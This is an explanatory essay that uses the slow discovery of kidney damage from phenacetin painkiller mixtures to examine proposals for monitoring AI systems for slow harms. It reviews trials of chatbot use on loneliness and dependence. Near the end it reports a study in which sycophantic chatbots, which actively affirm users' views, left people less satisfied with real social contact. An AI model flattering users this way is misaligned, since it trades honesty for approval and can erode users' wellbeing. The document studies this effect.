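# What the late discovery of harm from common painkillers teaches about monitoring AI systems for slow harms

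## How medicines are monitored after sale, and why slow harms escape early tests

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines once they are in use. Regulators, drug companies and national reporting centres do this work because tests before sale cannot reveal every harm. Harms that build up over years of use are the hardest to find. Phenacetin, a painkiller on sale from 1887, destroyed the kidneys of some heavy users, but doctors did not connect the damage to the drug until the 1950s. Researchers have proposed monitoring AI systems the way regulators monitor drugs. How well this would work for slow harms from AI depends a good deal on how well it works for slow harms from drugs.

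### The terms of drug safety

In *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002), the World Health Organization (WHO) defines the field broadly to include side effects, medication errors, counterfeit medicines, misuse and drugs that fail to work. Investigators use the same few terms to describe all of these problems.

*Exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, described by what it was, how much and for how long. "She took painkillers" is too vague to describe exposure in the way that "two tablets of a named mixture every day for six years" does. WHO points out that reports of harm cannot show how often a drug causes it without data on how much of the drug people consumed. Forty reports of liver failure would suggest a much higher rate of harm if ten thousand people took the drug than if ten million did.

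*Latency* is the time between the start of exposure and the point at which harm can be detected. An allergic rash from an antibiotic may appear within hours, while a cancer caused by a drug may take many years. Long latency can also lead investigators to blame the wrong product. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a patient who takes a cell-killing drug for a long time and then starts a new medicine. If the damage from the old drug appears after the switch, investigators may attribute it to the new one.

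The *background rate* is how often an outcome occurs in people who were not exposed. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, used one in a 1961 letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, he compared a background rate of about 1.5% for congenital malformations with a rate of up to 20% among the babies of women who had taken the drug. The 20% figure was alarming only because it was so far above the background rate.

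That letter was a *signal*, which is information suggesting a possible new link, not yet tested, between a product and a harm. A signal usually requires more than one report. Regulators may act on a signal and later revise their decision. The Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), which examined Britain's system for reporting suspected drug reactions, includes sertindole among its examples. Reports of sudden cardiac death led to the drug's withdrawal in 1998, and it returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

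### Why trials before approval miss rare and late harm

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it on a small number of volunteers in clinical trials. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, put the usual maximum at 3,000 participants, and the Stationery Office review notes that a wholly new compound may reach the market after tests on as few as 1,500. The volunteers also differ from later users, because trials tend to leave out the youngest and oldest patients, people with several illnesses and people who take other drugs. Trials are often much shorter than the time a patient with a chronic illness will spend taking the drug.

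How much a small trial can miss is a matter of simple probability. Suppose that n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, warns against concluding that the drug is safe, and gives a rule for what one may conclude instead. Let each person's true risk be p, and let the cases be independent of each other. The chance of seeing no case at all among n people is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less plausible a clean result becomes. Taking 5% as the limit of plausibility, the largest risk still compatible with the result satisfies

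(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after no cases among n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. (The approximation is good enough for samples of more than about 30.)

With n = 3,000, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A trial of the usual maximum size could therefore find no cases of the harm even if the drug injures one user in every thousand, which would mean 1,000 injuries if a million people later took it. With 1,500 participants, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

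WHO estimates that a fatal blood disorder affecting 1 patient in 5,000 will probably be noticed only after about 15,000 patients have taken the drug. A trial of 3,000 people has a roughly 55% chance of including no cases.

WHO adds that 15,000 is enough only if the background rate is zero or the causal link is clear in some other way, and for slow harms this condition is a bigger problem than the figure itself. A very rare blood disorder nearly meets the condition, but kidney disease, cancer and depression do not, because many people develop them without the drug. Suppose 1% of people would get an illness during the trial anyway, and the drug adds one case per thousand. With 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, we would expect 15 cases in the placebo group and 16 or 17 in the drug group. Chance alone commonly produces a gap of five or six cases between groups of this size, so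 nobody could conclude anything from the extra one or two.

The rule of three also leaves out time, because n counts people, not years. A trial that follows 3,000 people for six months can set an upper limit on the risk only within those six months. Nobody in it has five years of exposure, so for a harm that takes five years to appear, the relevant n is zero and the trial sets no limit on the risk. Recruiting ten times as many people for the same six months could reveal rarer early harms, but not this one. Detecting a late harm requires longer follow-up, and if the harm is also rare, a study must follow very many people for many years, which is roughly why so few studies of that kind exist.

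A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. If no one measures kidney function, a trial can finish with no recorded kidney damage even though several participants' kidneys were damaged.

Monitoring after sale is meant to fill these gaps. Studies of a drug in ordinary use can cover more people, a wider range of patients and doses, and a longer period. In Europe, makers must also update their safety reports at set points in a drug's life. The first system regulators built, though, was much simpler.

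### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

According to institutional histories, most governments set up their modern reporting systems in response to thalidomide, whose harm was fast and very easy to recognise. Slow disasters like phenacetin were not the origin of these systems, even though trials are least able to find slow harms.

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1956 and in Britain in April 1958. In 1959, doctors in Germany reported the first affected babies, who had phocomelia, a severe limb malformation that is otherwise rare. According to the Stationery Office review, the manufacturer strongly denied any connection while the number of cases grew. Thalidomide came off the market in Germany on 27 November 1961 and in Britain on 2 December. The review puts the total at about 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them in Britain; *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives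 an estimate of 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died.

Few drug harms could be easier to detect than this one. The injury was visible at birth, less than nine months after the mother took the drug. She had taken it in early pregnancy, a short period that she could remember and date. One obstetrician with a good memory for his own patients could notice the pattern. Even so, about two years passed between the first cases and the drug's withdrawal.

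Britain had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines before this. In June 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and on 4 May 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country. He asked them to report "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment", promptly and without waiting for proof. Doctors reported on reply-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name. Within its first year the scheme was receiving up to 100 cards a week.

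WHO also set up its international programme after thalidomide had exposed the limits of testing before sale, according to *Drug Surveillance* (1994), the proceedings of a conference held by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). In 1963 the World Health Assembly passed resolution 16.36, which called for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions" (quoted on WHO's *Networks* page). A pilot project with 10 member countries followed in 1968. Medsafe (2018), New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes it as a three-year trial of whether global reporting was feasible. By 2002 the programme had 67 national centres, and it now covers more than 170 countries and territories.

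The United States is a partial exception, because its national reporting scheme is older than the thalidomide disaster. According to a timeline published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, a nationwide investigation in 1952 tied the antibiotic chloramphenicol to nearly 180 cases of often deadly blood disease. Two years later the agency began a voluntary programme of reaction reporting with hospital pharmacists and medical record librarians. But like the injuries from thalidomide, the blood disease was severe and unusual, so hospitals were likely to notice it. *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, a history of drug safety in Britain, treats thalidomide as the main turning point there.

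This history shaped the method. Doctors fill in a card when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm, which suits harms they are likely to suspect. The founders wanted more than these cards, and a WHO meeting in 1971 also asked for systematic monitoring of populations, reviews of health statistics and data on drug use. Yet three decades later WHO still called several parts of the work on latent and long-term effects "rather neglected until now".

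### What a slow harm from AI would be

When an AI system fails suddenly, there is usually a specific event to examine. For example, a program misses a tumour on a scan and the patient goes home untreated, or a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The event has a date, a faulty output and quite possibly a log.

A slow-onset harm appears only after months or years of use, often through accumulation, and it might leave none of these traces. A radiologist who reads scans with AI assistance for three years might gradually lose the ability to read them alone, or someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might see friends slightly less each month. These examples are hypothetical, and it would take studies to find out whether such things happen. Each answer along the way may be correct and even helpful. The harm is the difference between the person's condition after years of use and what it would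 have been without the system, which nobody can observe directly. Radiologists also lose skills and people lose touch with friends for other reasons, and the background rate is probably not small.

A slow harm is different from a fast harm that people notice late. A hospital algorithm that underrates the needs of one racial group does damage from its first day, even if years pass before anyone checks. A competent audit of its outputs could have found the fault in the first week. Detecting the radiologist's lost skill would require examining the radiologist, because the AI's outputs have nothing wrong with them.

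### The proposal to borrow from drug safety

Applying this kind of monitoring to algorithms is called *algorithmovigilance*. The term comes from Peter Embí, a physician and specialist in medical data who then led the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, Embí recalls being asked at a meeting in Portland, Oregon, how to deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning in health care. He answered that something akin to pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, would be important. Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) shows that the term was in public use by December of that year.

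Later authors usually cite Embí's 2021 commentary in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) defines algorithmovigilance as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harm that algorithms do in health care. Embí's wording follows WHO's definition of pharmacovigilance nearly phrase for phrase, and Embí (2024) presented the same wording to a US federal advisory committee.

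The commentary responded to a study by IBM scientists comparing ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. Embí worried that an algorithm's performance changes when hospitals use it with different data, settings and staff, so a useful tool may become harmful. This is a good reason to keep monitoring the algorithm, though a less direct reason to keep monitoring the people who use it.

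Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into a programme. They took five practices from drug safety and proposed a counterpart for each.

| Practice | In drug safety | Proposed for AI in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more varied populations, with longer follow-up | Tests on data from other hospitals and other periods; checks on the effects on staff and patients |
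| Case reporting | Patients, clinicians and makers report suspected reactions, with details of drug and dose | Patients, clinicians and developers report an "adverse AI-system reaction", with the software version and the events before it |
| Data standardisation | A shared dictionary of medical terms for reports | Shared terms for data, models and test results |
| Causality assessment | Stop the drug and see whether the reaction resolves; give it again and see whether it returns | Reproduce the error; test the contribution of each component in turn |
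| Dissemination | Product summaries and leaflets that list side effects by frequency | Similar documents for clinicians and patients; a public database of adverse events |

Much of this looks sensible for sudden failures. Balendran and colleagues focus mostly on errors and incidents, and they cite an international count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014 to show the scale. In one respect, AI failures are even easier to investigate than harms from medicines, because an engineer can often run the same model on the same input repeatedly, changing one component at a time, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

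The table's comparison between drugs and AI fits slow harms less well, as two of its rows show. Longer follow-up is one strength of drug studies after approval, but it has no real equivalent in the AI column. Data from a later period can show whether the model still performs, but not whether its users are worse off than they were three years earlier. Causality assessment has a similar gap, since the proposed method for AI begins by reproducing an error, and a slow harm may involve no error. Stopping the exposure and watching for recovery, as is done with drugs, would be closer to what is needed, though a lost skill might not return.

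The paper acknowledges that AI systems differ from drugs. Their performance depends on workflows and other software as well as on patients, and developers can update them far more easily than a chemist can change a drug. Easy updating lets a developer correct a fault quickly once someone finds it. But it also makes slow harms harder to study, because a person who has used "the same" assistant for three years may have used a series of different models under one name, and it is then hard even to say what that person was exposed to.

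The idea has spread since then, mostly as a recommendation rather than a working system. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint article, treats the term as established and calls for a monitoring plan before deployment, with baseline performance, alert thresholds and criteria for withdrawal. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, reports that many organisations still lack a practical model for doing this day to day. Balendran and colleagues argue by analogy and do not test whether their five practices would have caught a given harm sooner. An obvious first test for slow harms would be a drug whose damage took decades to recognise.

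## How kidney damage from phenacetin was missed and then found

For about sixty years after phenacetin went on sale in 1887, doctors looked for its dangers mostly in the hours after a dose, because related painkillers could poison people quickly. They found the kidney damage only after many people had taken phenacetin mixed with caffeine several times a day for years.

### The survey of 1909

In the early 1900s the painkiller that alarmed doctors was acetanilide, a chemical relative of phenacetin. *The Dangers of Acetanilid* (1904), an American editorial, suggested that the drug might explain a recent rise in sudden deaths from heart disease, since druggists and department stores freely sold headache powders containing it.

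The Bureau of Chemistry, an office of the US Department of Agriculture, later asked 925 physicians what harm they had seen from acetanilide, phenacetin and a third drug, antipyrin. It published its report as *The harmful effects of acetanilid, antipyrin, and phenacetin* (Kebler, Morgan and Rupp, 1909). A British journal printed the main figures that December in *The Harmful Effects of Acetanilide, Antipyrin, and Phenacetin* (1909), along with a count of cases from the medical literature of 1884 to 1907.

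| Drug | Poisonings (survey) | Deaths (survey) | Habitual use (survey) | Poisonings (literature) | Deaths (literature) | Habitual use (literature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetanilide | 614 | 16 | 112 | 297 | 13 | 32 |
| Antipyrin | 105 | 5 | 7 | 488 | 10 | not known |
| Phenacetin | 95 | 7 | 17 | 70 | 3 | 1 |

Phenacetin was the most widely used of the three drugs but accounted for the fewest poisonings in the survey, 95 of 814. The Bureau's counts did not include consumption figures, so nobody could calculate a rate, but phenacetin very probably poisoned a smaller share of its users than the other two did. The evidence on deaths was less clear, because phenacetin had caused more than antipyrin in the survey but fewer in the literature. Physicians preferred phenacetin because they thought it less harmful, and they were probably right about sudden poisoning.

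A survey of poisonings could not have revealed slow kidney damage, even if the damage had been common, because the physicians reported harm they had already blamed on a drug, and they blamed phenacetin when something happened soon after a dose. *Coal Tar Antipyretics*, an early medical article, lists heavy sweating, dizziness and laboured breathing as the usual complaints, with collapse and blue skin in rare cases, and adds that recovery always followed. If a patient's kidneys had failed after ten years of headache powders, the doctor would have diagnosed chronic nephritis, a familiar disease, and would have had no particular reason to ask about headaches. Doctors also did not always know who used the drugs, since nearly half of the poisoned patients had taken them without a prescription.

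The figures for habitual use were the most relevant to kidney damage. The 925 physicians reported 17 cases of habitual phenacetin use, or about one for every 54 physicians. Because the physicians were questioned only once, their answers could not show what later happened to these people. Even if all 17 had later died of kidney failure, hardly any physician would have seen two such deaths.

There may also have been very little kidney damage to find in 1909. MSD Manuals' *Analgesic Nephropathy*, a current clinical reference, gives 2 kg as an example of a lifetime painkiller intake that leads to the disease. Of the physicians who used phenacetin, 70% gave no more than 5 grains (about a third of a gram) at a time. A patient taking one such dose every day would reach 2 kg after roughly 17 years, and phenacetin had been on sale for only 22 years.

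### Mixtures, caffeine and a factory habit

The way people took the drug changed. According to *Obituary to analgesic nephropathy* (Mihatsch, Khanlari and Brunner, 2006), the early painkillers caused acute complications but no long-term harm as long as people took them on their own. Manufacturers then combined them with one another and with caffeine, hoping for a stronger effect and fewer side effects. Use of these mixtures became widespread in the 1940s and early 1950s, and many people became addicted.

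In Australia the popular mixture was the APC powder, named after aspirin, phenacetin and caffeine, which shops had sold since the 1920s. A sachet might contain 420 mg of aspirin, 420 mg of phenacetin and as much caffeine as two or three espressos, according to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). NHMRC partly attributes users' addiction to caffeine withdrawal, which commonly causes headaches and so would have given users who stopped a new reason to take a powder. This explanation is plausible but disputed. *Case-control study on analgesics and nephropathy (SAN)*, by Heinemann, Garbe and colleagues (2005), mentions an expert meeting that found no evidence that caffeine makes people dependent on painkillers.

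The best-documented habit of taking phenacetin developed in Huskvarna, a Swedish town whose main employer was the Husqvarna arms factory. A local doctor, Herman Hjorton, had mixed a powder for his foster daughter's migraine from 0.5 g of phenacetin, 0.5 g of phenazone (antipyrin) and 0.15 g of caffeine. The town pharmacy sold it without a prescription. A Glasgow firm made it under licence from 1917 as Askit, and it is recommended to women for period pain on a packet held by University Health Network, a Canadian hospital group.

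Hjorton died in 1923, before his powder became popular. Svensk Medicinhistorisk Tidskrift (2025), a Swedish journal of medical history, describes what followed at the factory. Workers on piece rates found they could work faster and earn more by taking a powder, and older men taught the habit to new ones. By 1941 customers were buying a thousand powders at a time, some to resell illegally at double the price. In the 1950s the pharmacy sold more than 8,000 packets a day. By the end of a shift so many white wrappers lay on the factory floor that people called the powders "sippor", after the wood anemone. Offering someone a powder was as ordinary as offering a cigarette. Heinemann and colleagues add that apprentices received sachets as tips for small errands.

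Some workers sprinkled two packets on their morning sandwich and took up to ten more during the day. Ten packets contain 5 g of phenacetin, so a worker taking ten a day would reach a total of 2 kg in 400 days. At one typical 1909 dose a day, it would have taken 17 years. In effect, these workers were taking a different product from the one the American physicians had judged, though the active ingredient was the same.

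### The first suspect was the wrong drug

Around 1950 two doctors in Zurich, the clinician O. Spühler and the pathologist H. Zollinger, noticed that chronic interstitial nephritis, a slow inflammation and scarring of the tissue between the kidney's tubules, was becoming more common. In 1953 they described 44 patients, 30 of whom had been autopsied. In their summary they named sulfonamides and antibiotics as the possible cause, because the disease had appeared as those drugs came into wide use. This reasoning was sensible but weak, because the timing fitted any product whose sales grew in the same period, including painkiller mixtures.

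The better clue, in the body of the paper, was that 13 of the 44 patients had been heavy users of Saridon or other headache remedies. Spühler and Zollinger noticed this but could not tell whether the habit had ruined the kidneys or whether failing kidneys, which also cause constant headaches, had led to the habit. The second possibility is an example of *reverse causation*, in which an early stage of an illness leads to the exposure that appears to cause it. Later accounts usually date the discovery to this paper, although the word phenacetin does not appear in it. The two men settled on mixtures containing phenacetin only afterwards.

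Doctors in Basel soon had a much stronger series of cases. For *Die primär chronische interstitielle Nephritis*, Gsell, v. Rechenberg and Miescher (1957) asked their patients how many tablets they had taken and for how long. All 21 Basel patients with the disease were heavy users. They had taken 10,000 to 200,000 tablets of 0.25 g each, or 2.5 to 50 kg of phenacetin, typically over 7 to 15 years.

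Gsell and colleagues had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 patients were heavy users. Even if half of all similar people in Basel had been heavy users, which is surely too many, the probability that 21 patients picked at random would all be heavy users would be 0.5²¹, or about one in two million. This calculation rules out chance but not other explanations. Doctors who already suspected painkillers may have been more likely to diagnose the disease in people who took them. Reverse causation was also possible. The disease began with a silent stage that doctors could not reliably detect, so nobody could tell whether the kidney trouble or the tablets had come first.

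Another of their findings was clearer evidence that the drug caused harm. They tagged the red blood cells of 33 heavy users with radioactive chromium and found that the cells died early, even in some users who did not have nephritis. They saw the same effect on blood cells in animals, but short experiments failed to produce the kidney disease itself.

Autopsy records in Basel showed how new the disease was. F. Gloor, a pathologist there, went through cases of chronic interstitial nephritis and noted which also had *papillary necrosis*, the death of the tips of tissue through which urine drains out of the kidney. Mihatsch and colleagues report that he found it in 2.7% of the cases from 1938–42 and in 57% of those from 1958–62. Pathologists in the second period knew about the suspected link to phenacetin and probably looked harder, which may explain some of the increase. But looking harder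 is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, since advanced papillary necrosis is visible to the naked eye.

Twelve years after doctors first described the kidney disease, N. Hultengren and colleagues in Sweden reported tumours of the urinary tract in heavy users of phenacetin. IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, has since recorded many such cases. Doctors took more than a decade to report this second slow harm even though they were already watching these patients closely.

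### How the kidney fails

Researchers discovered the stages of the disease in reverse order. Spühler and Zollinger thought the original injury was the inflammation between the tubules. In the 1960s Gloor and the Australian pathologist Alistair Burry argued that the papillae died first and the inflammation followed. In the 1970s several groups found an even earlier change in the smallest blood vessels, and Mihatsch and his co-workers later showed that the damage began there.

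The body turns about 70% of a dose of phenacetin into paracetamol and the rest into other substances, some highly toxic. The toxic products injure the capillaries in the inner part of the kidney and in the lining of the urinary tract, and the capillary walls thicken and harden (*capillary sclerosis*). The papillae at the tips of the inner kidney then lose their blood supply and die. The tissue that drained through a dead papilla becomes inflamed and scarred, and the outer layer of the kidney, which filters the blood, wastes away. Eventually both kidneys shrink and fail.

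Much of this happens without symptoms. After the silent stage, the Basel patients became anaemic and could no longer concentrate their urine, but their blood pressure rose only when their kidneys were close to total failure. A doctor who relied on blood pressure would have found the damage too late to do much about it. Many Australian patients also had the disease for years without knowing, until an infection or another strain exposed it. Mihatsch and colleagues think the first injury to the capillaries may have come decades before the diagnosis.

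The evidence could also disappear. Capillary sclerosis, the change that identifies phenacetin as the cause, heals completely if a person stays off the drug for 20 to 30 years, but the papillae remain dead. A pathologist who examined such a patient late in life would find badly damaged kidneys but no capillary sclerosis.

### Grimlund at Huskvarna

Kurt Grimlund became the factory doctor at Husqvarna in 1952. He noticed that many people in the town of Huskvarna were dying of uraemia, the poisoning of the blood that follows kidney failure. He compared causes of death there with those in Fagersta, a similar industrial town. From 1952 to 1961, uraemia caused 6.5% of deaths in Huskvarna and 3% in Fagersta. Men made up 78% of the uraemia deaths in Huskvarna, while in Fagersta and in Sweden as a whole, uraemia deaths hardly differed between the sexes.

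He then compared phenacetin sales. In 1959 pharmacies in Huskvarna sold 54.6 g per inhabitant, equivalent to about 109 powders each. In Fagersta and two other industrial towns the figure was 5 to 6 g. The true gap was probably wider, because many people from Huskvarna bought their powders in neighbouring Jönköping.

Comparing towns could not show whether the powder or something else in the factory, such as a solvent or a metal, had caused the excess deaths among men in a factory town, so Grimlund needed to know what individual workers had taken. When he tried to hand out questionnaires, workers in many departments burned them, and he received death threats. Many workers denied using the powder at all. He succeeded only after he had explained the purpose better and combined the questions with a health check. He found that 65% of the workers with kidney disease were heavy users. Most users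 said they had started because of pain and continued because of the pace of work.

Grimlund published these results in 1963 as *Phenacetin and renal damage at a Swedish factory*. The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the powder was so common in the factory that many healthy workers must have been heavy users too. Evidence from other places strengthened the case that phenacetin was the cause. In Basel, signs of past phenacetin abuse were twice as common in women as in men, and in Queensland women got the kidney disease far more often than men. A hazard found only in the Swedish factory could not explain those cases, but phenacetin was used in all three places.

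### An outsider in Melbourne

Priscilla Kincaid-Smith, a kidney specialist and pathologist, moved from London to Melbourne at the end of 1958. NHMRC recounts that on her first day at the Alfred Hospital she saw three sets of kidneys with papillary necrosis in the autopsy room. The pathologist in charge told her the condition was common there. She had never seen it at the Hammersmith Hospital in London, where she had visited the autopsy room daily.

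He had seen far more of these kidneys than she had, but she knew another hospital where the condition did not occur, which gave her a background rate for comparison. Without one, doctors may mistake a harm that has become common in a place for an ordinary feature of the local patients.

Kincaid-Smith's colleague Ken Fairley questioned patients whose kidneys were failing and found that they took 30 or 40 doses of APC powder a day, and one took 100. Many of them passed small black fragments in their urine, which Kincaid-Smith identified as pieces of dead papilla. She and her team then surveyed the autopsies of all patients who died at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, whatever the cause, and found papillary necrosis in 8.7%. It was more common in summer, when dehydration reduces the flow of blood to the papillae.

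The team also fed APC mixtures to rats. At doses equivalent to the patients', about half of the rats developed papillary necrosis within six to nine months, and at twice the dose it took 8 to 14 weeks. The animal experiments in Basel may have failed partly because they ended too soon. The rat experiments did not settle which ingredient was to blame. The team could not confirm any damage from phenacetin alone, but high doses of aspirin did cause damage, and Nanra, Stuart-Taylor and colleagues (1978), in *Analgesic nephropathy*, thought that aspirin was the main poison in the mixture. Mihatsch and colleagues blame only mixtures containing phenacetin, and the dispute over the other painkillers went on for decades.

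Ranjit Nanra, who had worked with Kincaid-Smith, studied 500 patients around Newcastle in New South Wales. Those with kidney disease had usually taken 3 to 12 powders a day for 5 to 15 years before anyone noticed the disease. If each powder contained 420 mg of phenacetin, their lifetime totals were between 2.3 and about 28 kg, almost entirely within the range that Gsell and colleagues had found in Basel. The Basel group had asked about different products but found similar doses over similar lengths of time.

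### Two ways to count the delay

For most of the 66 years between phenacetin's launch in 1887 and the 1953 paper, few people took enough of the drug to get the disease, so it would be unfair to say that doctors overlooked the disease for all of that time.

Heavy use became widespread in Switzerland in the 1940s. If the disease took 7 to 15 years to develop, the first large group of patients should have appeared around 1950, when Spühler and Zollinger began to describe them. Gloor's figure of 2.7% for 1938–42 also suggests that there had been little to find before then. By this count, the Swiss doctors noticed the disease almost as soon as it became common, and most of their delay was in finding the right cause.

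The record of detecting the harm is worse elsewhere. Workers in Huskvarna were buying powders by the thousand in 1941, 11 years before Grimlund took up his post and 22 years before he published. Australian shops had been selling APC powders for about three decades when Kincaid-Smith arrived, though it isn't clear when very heavy use began there.

Even this shorter delay was partly latency, which doctors could not reduce if they waited for kidneys to fail. They might have detected the harm sooner by looking for an earlier sign, possibly the short-lived blood cells that Gsell and colleagues measured, but they had no reason to measure those cells until someone suspected phenacetin.

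### The scale by 1980

The number of patients kept growing long after the discovery. By 1980, kidney damage from painkillers accounted for around 20% of patients starting dialysis or transplant treatment in Belgium and Australia, and for over 25% in Switzerland, according to Mihatsch and colleagues. In Newcastle it eventually accounted for half of all dialysis patients. In Australia as a whole, the number of new patients with the disease peaked at about 120 to 130 a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By then the disease had become less common in Denmark and in Sweden, which had restricted phenacetin in the early 1960s.

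These shares depend on which patients received treatment and on how doctors decided the cause, so comparisons between countries are rough. Autopsies avoid the first problem. In Basel between 1978 and 1980, pathologists found capillary sclerosis in about 4% of the people they examined. Many people with this condition died of something else, and no register of kidney patients would have included them. In more than 2,000 autopsies in Queensland, Burry's team also found that painkillers had often damaged the kidneys of people who died of other causes.

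Counts of patients and deaths still could not show how large the risk was for a heavy user. Dubach, Rosner and colleagues (1978), in *Epidemiological study in Switzerland*, point out that no study up to 1967 had measured that risk. By 1978 they had spent years following a group of working women to measure it.

### What made the damage detectable

Doctors found this disease without a reporting scheme, a register of users or a planned long-term study, but they had some advantages that are easy to overlook.

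One thing that helped doctors find the harm was how unusual the lesion was. Kidney failure has many causes, but papillary necrosis in both kidneys was so rare outside the places where people used these powders that a few cases could stand out. Capillary sclerosis was even more specific, and pathologists came to treat it as proof of phenacetin abuse. Thalidomide, too, caused a rare and distinctive injury. If phenacetin had only made ordinary kidney disease somewhat more common, Kincaid-Smith would have seen nothing odd on her first day. A radiologist who had lost skill by relying on AI would show no such distinctive sign, and would look much like one who had never been very good.

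The lesion was useful only because hospitals performed so many autopsies. The papillae lie deep inside the kidney, and in the early stages patients had no symptoms that would have led a doctor to examine their kidneys. Routine autopsies let pathologists inspect the kidneys of people nobody had suspected of having kidney disease. They also left records from before the mixtures became popular. Nobody had collected these records to study phenacetin, but Gloor could compare his cases with them twenty years later.

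Finally, heavy users lived and worked close together in Huskvarna, Newcastle and the Swiss watch factories, where workers could help themselves to free painkillers. If they had been scattered across their countries, their deaths would have been hard to notice in the national figures. Suppose a region has a hundred towns of equal size. Uraemia causes 6.5% of deaths in one town, as in Huskvarna, and 3% in the other 99, as in Fagersta. The regional figure is then 3.035%. A doctor in the one town would see about twice as many deaths from uraemia as expected, but an official with only the regional total would have no reason to investigate.

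## What studies have found about slow harms from AI use

The slow harms that researchers suspect from AI leave no visible mark like the kidney damage pathologists could see from phenacetin, so most studies use questionnaires or test what people can do without the AI. Most randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets which treatment, last two to four weeks. Few studies run for a year or more, and most of those are not randomised. The effects found are small and often mixed, and some favour AI.

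### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to OpenAI's ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or to use one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

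People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone whose month was going badly might well have talked to it more. Daily use averaged about five minutes and ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Reverse causation is as hard to rule out here as it was for Spühler and Zollinger with headache remedies.

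One way around the problem is to assign people different kinds of AI and compare the results. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations. Adding a positive multiple of the vector made the model warmer and more personal, and a negative one made it colder and more formal, so the multiple worked rather like a dose. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different doses for four weeks, with a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday.

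Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. Social health did not differ detectably either. However, people with warm models showed more attachment. They reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

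Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one. The 23% probably includes a lot of noise, since another 14% showed the opposite pattern, liking the AI more without wanting it more. The extra cases under warm models are better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to a model.

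All of these participants used AI, so the trial could not show whether using AI at all makes people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that played word games instead. The 183 participants used the chatbot or played the games for ten minutes a day for three weeks, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

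A chatbot's flattery may matter more than its warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, which they define as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. They followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. The gap is small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated.

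#### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closest to testing ordinary use. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to lose access to more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The design resembles taking patients off a suspected drug to see whether they recover.

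People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than people who did not, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small difference. If two groups differ by that much, a random person from the less lonely group will be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The people who gave up AI also met more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

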